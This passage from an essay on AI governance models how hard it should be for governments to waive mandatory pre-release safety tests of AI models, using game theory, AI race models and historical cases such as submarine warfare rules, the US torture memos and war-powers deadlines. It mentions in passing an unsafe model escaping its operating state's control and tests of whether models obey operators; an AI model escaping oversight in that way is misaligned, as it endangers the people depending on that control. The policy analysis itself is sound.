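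*The Emergence of Political Accountability* (Bidner and Francois, 2013) shows in a model that citizens are more willing to punish an abuse when they expect citizens to punish abuses in future. A country can settle into a habit of punishing leaders or excusing them. That supports Hamilton's worry about precedents, and it suggests that a gate people have defended in calm years is more likely to hold in a crisis. Fear doesn't always silence people, however. In July 2025, Ukrainians protested in the middle of a war and got their government to restore the independence of two anti-corruption agencies.

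A frightened government may give little weight to the future. In *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, the legal scholar David Law (2005) concluded that fear of future retaliation is not always enough to make a regime keep its promises, particularly when its survival is at stake. He drew on work by Weingast and the economic historian Douglass North about English and French kings, who needed huge loans for their rivalry. The kings knew that lenders might refuse them next time, but they still broke promises when they were desperate for money. The English crown, for example, once seized bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping.

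But the same history also provides the best argument for accepting limits during a rivalry. After 1688, only Parliament could authorise taxes, and judges with secure posts protected property. Lenders came to trust the English crown's promises, so it could borrow far more at much lower interest rates. The French monarchy accepted no comparable limits, could not raise as much money for war and eventually went bankrupt. Developers, investors and allies may likewise cooperate more readily with a government they trust to keep its rules.

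The parallel has limits, because lenders knew at once when a king failed to repay them, while allies might never hear of a skipped test. Even so, in Cason and Mui's version of the game, impatience alone ends cooperation only when players value the future at less than a quarter of the present.

### Who could punish a one-party state?

In a one-party state, no opposition party is waiting to take over, and elections reveal little about what people think. Any penalty for breaking a gate would have to come from people whose support the leader needs, most likely senior party figures, the military or foreign partners.

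Elites have sometimes imposed limits on a ruler without the public's help. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* found that the original charter did not meet the theory's conditions for self-enforcement, but that the reissued charter did and effectively constrained the government. However, *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) pointed out that elites have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks. Party figures who move against a leader therefore take a serious risk, and they are unlikely to take it over a safety certificate. They might if the untested model threatened them personally, for instance by helping the leader watch them or manage without them.

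The military would often gain from the breach. Generals may refuse a system they think will fail in battle, but that helps a gate only where its tests measure what generals care about. Fearon also noted that a ruling faction that controls the army may prefer to fight after losing an election, so a threat from civilians may not worry such a faction much.

Foreign partners could punish a breach by withholding chips or investment, or by abandoning their own restraint, but they would first have to detect it. The partner with the strongest interest in punishing it may be the rival that the government already regards as an enemy. A one-party state might still keep to a gate because its leaders feared an accident. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from a gate that the state ignored, so a democracy that feared such a state would have little reason to relax.

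### Predictions for a gate, and how they could fail

The theory predicts that governments will evade a gate by secret or disguised means more often than they openly defy it. Compliance should be strongest when they have to publish every waiver, when an organised group loses something definite, and when the danger is serious but distant. It should be weakest when the rival seems weeks away and the harm from skipping the test falls on nobody in particular. Resistance should come mainly from competitors, legislators and testing bodies, and the wider public should join in only if these groups persuade it. The theory does not specify how severe the consequences of a waiver should be.

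The claim that visibility helps a rule enforce itself would be weaker if leaders had repeatedly and openly broken a clear rule, harmed a powerful group that had a long future to protect, and faced no consequences. It would also be weaker if governments waived a gate just as often, and for equally weak reasons, whether the waivers were public or secret, because visibility would then make no difference. If officials kept to a gate equally well where nobody could catch them, a sense of duty or fear of accidents would explain their behaviour better.

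The theory is hard to refute with a single case because Weingast's game has more than one stable outcome. A determined supporter can afterwards explain punishment of a leader as successful coordination among citizens and inaction as a failure to coordinate. A fair test has to establish, without relying on the outcome, how clear the line was, who could see the breach and how strong the injured group was.

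## Models of how hard a waiver should be

Weingast's game explains why a leader might suffer for breaking a rule, but not how much the leader should suffer. If a minister can waive a release gate without consequence, the minister will do so whenever the test is inconvenient. If waiving it is too hard, the minister may hide the decision or persuade the legislature to repeal the law. Scholars have studied how hard a waiver should be for rules on inflation, tariffs and emergency powers. In each case the result depends on the waiver cost, which is the political, legal or procedural burden on a leader who sets a rule aside.

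### Overruling a central bank

A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break its promise once firms and unions have agreed wages on the assumption that prices will be stable, because printing extra money then raises output and employment for a while. Firms and unions know this, so they build higher inflation into their contracts, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The government can avoid this by handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but such a banker will do too little in a severe recession.

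The political scientist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in a 1992 model, which she restated in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003). The government does best if it appoints the strict banker but keeps the power to overrule the banker's decisions, with a penalty for doing so that is greater than zero but finite. If there were no penalty, the government would overrule the banker all the time and nobody would believe in low inflation. If overruling were impossible, the banker could ignore an economic disaster. With a penalty in between, the government accepts the banker's decisions in ordinary times but would overrule them in an extreme crisis. The banker foresees this and, in a crisis, gives way just enough that overruling isn't worth the penalty. The government therefore never overrules the banker in the model, but its power to do so still changes policy.

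A testing laboratory might behave the same way. If it knew that a minister would sign a waiver in a real crisis, it could offer to finish the most important tests in ten days, and no waiver would be recorded. Counting waivers would then understate how much the clause mattered. But while a central bank can compromise by adjusting interest rates a little at a time, the laboratory can compromise only if the law allows a shorter test or a certificate for limited uses, rather than just a pass or a fail.

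According to Lohmann, overruling hurts a government because audiences can punish it for doing so. Voters can remove the government but rarely follow technical excuses, while specialists can judge the excuses but have few votes. From 1973, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a monetary target every year and regularly missed it. It explained the misses to specialists, and its reputation did not suffer. The ideal audience could punish a breach and would know enough to forgive a justified one.

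For an AI gate, opposition legislators with access to intelligence might come closest to judging whether a waiver was justified, but this would be harder than judging a central bank's excuse. People can eventually tell from inflation figures whether the bank's excuse was justified. If a government waives a test and its rival does not attack, nobody can tell whether the waiver prevented an attack or the rival never planned one. Legislators who are as frightened as the government may therefore excuse every waiver.

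### Escape clauses in trade treaties

Trade treaties usually have an escape clause that lets a government suspend a promise for a while without leaving the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two countries that have promised each other low trade barriers. In every period, an unpredictable shock changes how much each government would gain politically by protecting its own firms. Each government can then keep its promise, use the escape clause and pay a penalty to return to good standing, or cheat, which ends cooperation for good.

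A government keeps its promise unless the gain from protection exceeds the penalty, in which case it uses the escape clause and accepts the penalty. If the penalty is so high that a government would do better to abandon the treaty, nobody uses the clause, and the first large enough shock destroys the treaty. The treaty survives with a very low penalty, but governments use the clause so often that the treaty achieves little.

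A government pays the penalty because visible payment shows its partner that it means to return to the rules. No outside authority has to collect the penalty, and the treaty organisation only has to report whether the government has paid. A public waiver of a release gate could work similarly if the minister had to accept some visible burden, such as an independent inquiry afterwards.

The history of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) fits the model fairly well. Its main escape clause had strict terms: it required strong proof of injury and gave exporters a right to compensation or retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the anti-dumping clause, which lets a country tax imports sold unfairly cheaply and requires no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. They also avoided the escape clause by pressing foreign exporters to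 limit their own sales "voluntarily". The two clauses cover different complaints, so the escape clause's strict terms can't explain the whole difference in use. But GATT members evidently thought these terms were part of the problem, because in their last round of negotiations they banned the voluntary limits and suspended the right to retaliate during an escape's first three years.

Drafters of a gate face the same choice between blocking ways to avoid the formal waiver process and making a waiver easier to obtain. If a waiver requires a public statement and a vote, the ministry will prefer to have a government lawyer privately reinterpret "release".

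Arms control may be an exception. Rosendorff and Milner noted that treaties such as the one on intermediate-range missiles had no escape clause, only a right to withdraw after giving notice. They suggested that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. If they are right, an AI gate needs a waiver clause more than a missile treaty does, because news of a rival's progress can arrive at any time and both companies and generals will lobby.

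### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government has 100 occasions on which it could skip a safety test. On 70 of them, skipping the test would gain the country 2, because a slightly useful model would arrive a little earlier. On another 25, the gain is 6. On the remaining 5, a rival is about to do something serious and the gain is 20. Each skipped test causes an expected harm of 8.

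The leader takes credit for the gain and ignores the harm, so the leader waives whenever the gain exceeds the political penalty. The penalty falls on the leader, as lost votes or a lost career, and does not count as a loss to society.

| Rule | Tests skipped | Total gain | Total harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver at no cost | 100 | 390 | 800 | −410 |
| Waiver with a penalty of 8 | 5 | 100 | 40 | +60 |
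| Perfect ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 8, halved by shared fear | 30 | 250 | 240 | +10 |
| Penalty of 8, cut by four fifths | 100 | 390 | 800 | −410 |
| Ban that a leader can break secretly at a price of 15 | 5 | 100 | 40 | +60 |

Any penalty between 6 and 20 gives the same +60 as a penalty of 8, so drafters don't have to measure the harm exactly, as long as the penalty stops the ordinary cases but not the gravest ones. A penalty higher in this range is more likely to remain effective when public fear reduces it. A penalty of 14 still gives +60 if fear halves it, and +10 if fear cuts it by four fifths.

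Fear does this damage only if the public also feels it on occasions that don't warrant it. If the public forgives the leader only in the five gravest cases, the result stays at +60 however forgiving it is. A long rivalry is dangerous because it can make all 100 occasions look as grave as those five.

The perfect ban scores zero because it also stops the five worthwhile waivers, but a real ban will not be perfect. In the last row of the table, the leader can break the ban secretly, with a penalty of 15 for the trouble of hiding the model and the risk of exposure, and does so in the five gravest cases. The result is as good as an open waiver only if secrecy adds no harm. Secrecy probably would add harm, since no outsider could insist on partial tests or notice that something had gone wrong. If the harm of a secret breach reached 20, the benefit would disappear.

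The waiver cost must also stay below the cost of a secret breach. If an open waiver costs a leader 16 and a secret breach costs 15, the leader will choose the secret breach. Allowing for fear, the best waiver cost in this example is therefore just under 15. Drafters can raise it if concealment becomes riskier, for example through protection for whistleblowers.

All this holds only if some waivers are worth having. A ban would be best if no occasion offered a gain above 8, or if the expected harm were much larger. Someone who thinks one skipped test in a hundred would cause a disaster with a harm of 5,000 should put the expected harm at 50 or more and prefer the ban, even though a leader might sometimes break it.

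### Delay and rising majorities

Drafters can also make the leader wait. Suppose a waiver takes 60 days but has no other requirements, and half the crises in each group end in that time. The leader then skips 50 tests instead of 100, and the loss falls from 410 to 205. If the pressure comes from a rivalry that lasts for years, the crises don't end in that time and the loss stays at about 410.

Delay alone deters no one, because a leader who loses nothing by applying can request a waiver for every model on the day its developer finishes it. Delay can also do the most damage when speed is most valuable. If waiting reduces the gain in each of the five gravest cases from 20 to 10, a penalty of 8 leaves a net gain of only 2 per case, or 10 in total.

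In 2004 the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a procedure that would let the government use emergency powers immediately after a terrorist attack, such as detaining people without the usual evidence, but make those powers steadily harder to extend. The executive could act alone for a week, or for up to two weeks if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. The first extension after that would need 60% of the votes, the next, two months later, 70%, and every later one 80%. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, and the executive would have to give them all its documents immediately. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully from the start.

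For an AI gate, this would avoid keeping a useful model from the armed forces in a sudden crisis. However, a dangerous model could do harm in its first two weeks that no later vote could undo. Drafters would also have to decide what starts the clock. If every new model began again at a simple majority, a government could replace its models every few months and never need 60%. Ackerman foresaw a similar trick. Under his plan, a government that lost a vote at the 80% stage would at first need 80% again, rather than a simple majority, to declare a new emergency, and the requirement would then fall in steps every two months.

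Ackerman designed the system for occasional attacks, which he thought did not threaten the survival of Western democracies. He doubted that any legal structure would protect liberty if attacks became too frequent. In a lasting AI rivalry, the 80% requirement would take effect after about half a year and work almost like a ban, and a government would be just as tempted to evade it.

A government may also not need emergency powers. If officials can stretch ordinary laws far enough, they have no reason to ask the legislature for a 60% vote. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, a reply to Ackerman, described how the US attorney general, John Ashcroft, announced a campaign of preventive detention after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ashcroft promised to use every law in his power, just as Robert Kennedy would have arrested a mobster for spitting on the sidewalk.

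### What a rival changes

The worked example treats the gain from skipping a test as a fixed number. In a race, that gain depends on what the rival does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

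Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all values between 0 and μ are equally likely. Each team then chooses

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. At this level, the benefit of a slightly better chance of winning exactly offsets the extra risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams raise it to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, on the other hand, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that know they are close together cut safety further.

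Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. A government that fears for its survival may have that preference. If the formula is extended to an enmity of 2, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

### A weapon that may harm its owner

Unlike most weapons, which mainly endanger the enemy, an unsafe AI model may also endanger the state that uses it, especially if it escapes that state's control. A government that believes this has its own reason to finish the test, regardless of what voters think.

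In the worked example, such a belief has the same effect as a penalty. A leader who counts the full harm of 8 skips only the five tests that are worth skipping, even with no political penalty. A leader who counts half the harm, 4, and faces a penalty that fear has halved from 8 to 4 does the same, because the two still total 8. The public's fear of a rival may reduce the political penalty, but it doesn't make the model safer to use.

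Researchers have built several models of how much danger would hold states back in an AI race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do better to race whatever its rival did. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

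*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how bad a state must think a catastrophe would be before it would pause. In the model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, and a rival's safe victory is worth 0. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas imply that a state should pause if its rival pauses and a catastrophe would mean a loss of more than about 1.6. If the rival races, the loss has to be more than about 8.9. Between these figures, both states pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

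The states in that model choose only once, and the 15% is a rough estimate based on surveys of experts. But the gap between the two thresholds suggests how much a state's willingness to keep a gate could depend on whether it believes its rival has one. A gate also requires much less of a state than a pause does, so a smaller danger might justify it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled a race in which two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk stays the same or grows as that lead grows. If the firms respond only to the current state of the race, both race when the risk is low, and when it is high both hold back until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels, either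 can happen. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but thought the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain in this model. By the same logic, a gate would be easier to keep if the laboratory could do its 60-day test in 20 days. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

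This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. Rival governments can react for years, so the newer model is probably the better guide, except in the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough, when there may be no time to respond.

### When that reason fails

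Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, showed how a government can believe there is a risk of catastrophe and still disregard it. In the model, one of two states deploys a powerful AI first and takes the prize, but if the AI is unsafe, both states suffer equally. Suppose the prize is worth 5, deployment costs 0.5, the AI has a 60% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe means a loss of 10 for each state. Going first is then worth 3 − 4 − 0.5 = −1.5 and going second is worth −4, so going first is better by 2.5. If the loss were 100, the figures would be −37.5 and −40, and the difference would still be 2.5. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice because a state that waits faces the same risk from its rival's AI.

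That depends on the strong assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. If waiting meant that nobody deployed one, it would be worth 0, and the state would wait. Tan, who considered states already racing, drew a similar contrast with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. Their model covers states that can still decide whether to race, and makes cooperation stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. A government's view of the hazard may therefore matter less than what it expects its rival to do during the 60-day test.

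Believing in the hazard can make a government hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10, going first is better than letting the rival go first by 4.5. If it counts as a loss of 100, going first is better by 22.5. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". By the same arithmetic, a state that trusts its rival's testing more than its own has a reason to wait, but governments rarely think that way about an enemy.

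Self-interest also fails to protect a gate if officials don't believe that the test measures a real danger, or if most of the harm would fall on foreigners or a later government. Sometimes the test also checks for an ability the government wants. The laboratory in the 60-day example certifies that a model gives no usable help with attacks on power grids. A defence ministry may want that help, in which case failing the test would make the model more attractive. The state has its own reasons to test whether a model obeys its operators, keeps secrets and behaves predictably, but when a test measures what a model could do to an enemy, the gate has to depend almost entirely on how hard the test is to waive.

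## Case studies of bans and slow exits under military threat

In the models, a ban on waivers encourages secret breaches, and a waiting period helps only if the emergency ends before the wait does. Older rules on submarine warfare, torture, landmines, public debt and the use of force are real cases to compare with these predictions. The rules on submarine warfare and torture were bans that no official could lawfully waive. The others allowed exit but made it slow or difficult by requiring notice, a large majority or the later consent of Congress.

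### Sinking merchant ships without warning

In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, and the naval powers later tried to outlaw the practice. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 (official printing, National Library of New Zealand) held submarines to the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. According to *Submarine and Place of Safety*, lifeboats counted as safe only if the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was close by.

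The article had no waiver clause and no expiry date. In November 1936, when most of the treaty was about to lapse, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan confirmed the rule in a separate protocol. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties to the protocol.

A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and the merchant ship could ram it, fire on it or radio for help. In 1935 Hyman Rickover, a lieutenant who later built the US nuclear navy as an admiral, wrote in a naval journal that the rules were impractical and that navies would have to abandon them whatever the treaties required. According to a book review from the Naval Submarine League, few people discussed the problem so openly. The navy's most senior officers studied it quietly and were planning unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan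 while lawyers still argued over the navy's draft instructions for conducting war.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. About four and a half hours later, at 5:52 p.m. in Washington, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered the fleet to begin unrestricted air and submarine warfare. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* describes the order as reversing the freedom of the seas, a principle of American foreign policy since the country's founding. American submarines later sank more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships.

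Officers had prepared this breach in private, and nobody responsible for it faced any consequences. At the Nuremberg trials, Allied prosecutors charged the German admiral Karl Dönitz with the same practice. His lawyer obtained a written statement from Admiral Chester Nimitz that the US Navy had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the first day. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the 1936 protocol but did not count this towards his sentence. They cited Nimitz's statement and a British order of 1940 to sink ships on sight in the strait between Denmark and Norway.

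Article 22 did shape the navy's behaviour before the war, when obeying it was easy. *Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup, 2010), a review of a book by the naval officer Joel Ira Holwitt, reports that many American submarine commanders expected to be held personally liable if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. Their training therefore differed from what they did in combat, and crews were less prepared for the war that their admirals expected to fight. A ban on untested AI models could have a similar effect if most of the armed forces trained without them while a few officials planned to use them anyway.

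### The torture ban and the secret memos

Article 2(2) of the UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, rules out any justification for torture, including war, the threat of war and public emergencies. The United States ratified the convention in 1994 and made torture by its officials abroad a federal crime.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared more and worse attacks, though few expected terrorists to destroy the state. In March 2002 the United States captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA wrongly believed to be one of al-Qaeda's most senior leaders. CIA lawyers asked the Justice Department to promise not to prosecute his interrogators, but the head of the department's criminal division refused. The CIA left Abu Zubaydah in isolation for 47 days while officials in Washington discussed what it could do to him.

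On 1 August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice, issued two secret memos. In the first, the office argued that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. It also argued that the criminal ban might be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations the president ordered in wartime, and that interrogators might be able to plead necessity. In the second, it approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face to make him feel he is drowning. The CIA's inspector general later counted at least 83 applications of water that month.

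The government thus got around the ban by secretly reinterpreting it, a little over four months after the capture. The treaty allowed no exceptions, so government lawyers narrowed the meaning of "torture" instead. Their memo stayed secret for 22 months, and the Justice Department withdrew it a few weeks after the press published it in June 2004. Publicity had less effect on the practice. In 2005 the department's lawyers secretly approved waterboarding again, although the CIA had stopped using it by then. President Obama formally ended the interrogation programme in January 2009.

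Few of the people responsible faced serious consequences. The Justice Department's ethics office found that the memos' main authors, John Yoo and Jay Bybee, had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official reduced the finding to "poor judgment". Bybee had already become a federal appeals judge. A criminal inquiry into the CIA's treatment of prisoners ended in 2012 without charges. The European Court of Human Rights, however, ordered Poland to pay damages to two men whom the CIA had held in a secret prison there.

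The ban had some effect, since CIA officials waited for legal cover before using the harshest methods. But the delay lasted only until a friendly office wrote the legal opinion they needed. A defence ministry that wants an untested AI model might look for a similar opinion, so a gate is safer if someone outside the executive can see how government lawyers interpret it.

### The Israeli ruling and the necessity defence

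Israel began by permitting physical force in interrogations. In 1987 an official commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, concluded that interrogators from the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, could use "a moderate measure of physical pressure". The detailed rules were secret. In 1998 the human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the service tortured at least 850 people a year.

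On 6 September 1999 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the service had no authority to use methods such as violent shaking and tying prisoners in painful positions. Israeli criminal law excuses people who had to commit an offence to prevent serious harm, and the government had treated this necessity defence as a standing permission. The court held that the defence might excuse an individual interrogator afterwards but could not authorise methods in advance. If the government wanted that authority, it had to ask parliament for a statute.

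A year later the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began, and suicide bombers killed hundreds of Israelis. Parliament still passed no such statute. Interrogators relied on the necessity defence instead, and the attorney general had already issued guidelines on when he might decline to prosecute. In 2002 a senior official told the newspaper *Haaretz* that since the ruling the service had used exceptional methods on 90 people it considered "ticking bombs".

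Ninety people in almost three years is far fewer than 850 a year. The lower figure is the service's own count of a narrow category and the higher one is a critic's estimate of all torture, so the two are not directly comparable. They still suggest that the court substantially restrained a security service during a wave of bombings.

The restraint later weakened. Investigators began to consult their superiors before using force, which made an excuse meant for unplanned emergencies more like advance permission. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a decision not to open a criminal investigation in one such case, and accepted that the need for information had to be immediate but the attack did not. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had helped bring the 1999 case, counted more than a thousand complaints and no indictments in the two decades after that case.

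The result resembles Oren Gross's proposal that officials break the law in an emergency and then confess, except that in this case the officials confessed to their superiors, not the public. An AI law that excused a minister for acting out of necessity could develop the same way unless the minister had to report publicly and someone outside the government judged the excuse.

The US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on the CIA programme found that agency lawyers had drafted a memo in November 2001 citing "the Israeli example" as a possible basis for a necessity defence. This gives some support to Hamilton's worry about precedents, although the CIA might have found another argument. Two countries are too few to show how often torture bans hold, but cross-country studies have tried to answer that question.

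### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Ottawa treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed it on 3 and 4 December 1997. A member can leave by giving six months' notice and explaining why, but a member that is at war when the six months end must stay until the war is over. The treaty has no waiver clause.

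Russia's neighbours stayed in the treaty for three years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's government announced the same plan two weeks later. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities. The three Baltic states gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026, eleven months after the joint recommendation.

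These withdrawals were a form of repeal, which governments carried out in public, with reasons and votes. All five states waited the full six months, but the wait made little difference because they had few mines to lay. Finland had destroyed about a million after it joined in 2012. Nine months after it left, *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) criticised the country's plan to buy a million new ones. Leaving a treaty does not automatically remove the national laws that support it. Estonia's own ban on transporting mines through its territory remained until parliament lifted it in October 2026, according to Ukrinform's *В Естонії скасували заборону на перевезення протипіхотних мін* (2026).

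The clause against leaving during a war may have made these governments leave earlier. If they had waited for a Russian attack, they would have had to stay in the treaty until the fighting ended, so they had a reason to leave in peacetime, before they knew whether they would need mines. An AI law that allowed waivers in calm times but blocked them in a crisis would create the same incentive, and a nervous government might push for repeal early.

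Ukraine was already at war and could not leave the Ottawa treaty. In July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts maintain that the treaty allows no suspension. If they are right, this was an open breach, although it resembled a derogation, which is a temporary, notified suspension of a legal duty that the law allows in an emergency. Ukraine had been moving towards this step for some time, since the United States had announced eight months earlier that it would supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. The suspension drew objections, but Ukraine's main allies kept supporting it.

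The withdrawals may harm civilians more than governments. Landmine Monitor, a research project of groups that campaign against mines, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020. The earliest of the five withdrawals took effect only in the last week of that year, so they can't explain the figure, and any harm from new minefields would come later.

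### Germany's debt brake

Since 2009 Germany's constitution has included a "debt brake", which limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for booms and recessions) to 0.35% of GDP. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can lift the limit fairly quickly after a natural disaster or in another emergency outside the state's control, but must adopt a plan to repay the extra borrowing. Changing the rule itself is harder because it requires a two-thirds majority in both houses.

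The waiver was challenged first. The government had obtained permission to borrow extra money during the COVID-19 pandemic and later moved €60 billion of the unused permission into a climate fund. The opposition, which held more than the quarter of Bundestag seats needed to bring such a case, sued. On 15 November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer, holding that the government had not adequately explained how the pandemic justified the spending and could not store up emergency borrowing for later years.

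The transfer came close to a pretextual waiver. The court could stop it because the opposition had a right to sue and the government had to connect its spending to the emergency it had declared. The law creating an AI gate could include both safeguards, although judges would find it harder to assess secret intelligence about a rival's model than a budget.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put Germany under military pressure, and about three months later parliament amended the constitution to allow a €100 billion defence fund outside the debt brake. In November 2024 the governing coalition collapsed over the budget. Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted to declare another emergency, partly to pay for aid to Ukraine, and his finance minister, Christian Lindner, refused. Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats then won the February 2025 election on a manifesto that promised to keep the debt brake.

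A few days after the election, President Trump quarrelled publicly with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and many Germans began to doubt that the United States would defend Europe. On 4 March Merz's party and the Social Democrats announced a plan to exempt most defence spending. The outgoing Bundestag approved it on 18 March by 513 votes to 207, and the upper house agreed three days later. The amendment exempts the part of spending on defence, intelligence, civil protection and aid to countries under unlawful attack that exceeds 1% of GDP. The parties hurried because the far right and the Left Party would together have had enough seats to block it in the new Bundestag.

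The government had amended the debt brake lawfully, and the last part of the process took 17 days. A two-thirds rule delays an amendment only while politicians disagree. The plan involved breaking a campaign promise and making concessions to the Greens, whose votes it needed. They obtained €100 billion for the climate fund from a new infrastructure package. The debt brake had still been a real constraint before the amendment, since it had restrained the government for years and helped bring down a coalition.

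But an emergency waiver would have needed renewal, whereas the exemption for defence has no end date. Politicians had defended the rule for more than a decade, and a few weeks of alarm led them to change it. If a release gate had no practical waiver for the armed forces, a frightened legislature might likewise exempt them altogether.

### The 60-day clock

The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 reverses the order of a release gate by letting the president act first and get approval later. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) explains that a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must stop using them within 60 days of the report unless Congress has authorised the operation. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

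In March 2011 the United States joined an air campaign in Libya against the forces of Muammar Gaddafi. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on 20 May. The Obama administration argued that the deadline did not apply because the air strikes did not amount to "hostilities", according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*. The Pentagon's top lawyer and the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel both disagreed, but the president followed the advice of other lawyers. On a single day in June, the House of Representatives refused both to authorise the operation and to restrict its funding. American forces stayed involved until the campaign ended in October, and Obama faced no consequences for the reinterpretation beyond some awkward votes.

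The Iran war is a larger test. American forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and President Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the deadline. A ceasefire began on 7 April. On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", although the US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April and had fired on an Iranian ship to disable it. Three days after the letter, the navy began an operation to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the operation "separate and distinct" from the war.

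Anderson finds the letter's argument weak, because the law also covers situations where fighting is clearly imminent, and a blockade depends on the threat of force. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* likewise concludes that the administration was violating the deadline. The administration appears not to have used the 30-day extension, which would have required it to certify that it was withdrawing the troops. The extension in the TikTok law went unused for a similar reason.

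Fighting resumed on 7 July. Trump sent Congress a new notice dated 10 July, which gave the administration another 60-day period, according to O'Brien, Shane and Satter (2026), in *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran*. *The War Clock Never Stopped*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, argued that the lull had been far too short to count as the end of the war. It added that presidents of both parties had also divided long conflicts into separate episodes. Congress had not authorised the war when the second period ended in early September. The war was still going on in late November, according to Anderson (2026), in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*.

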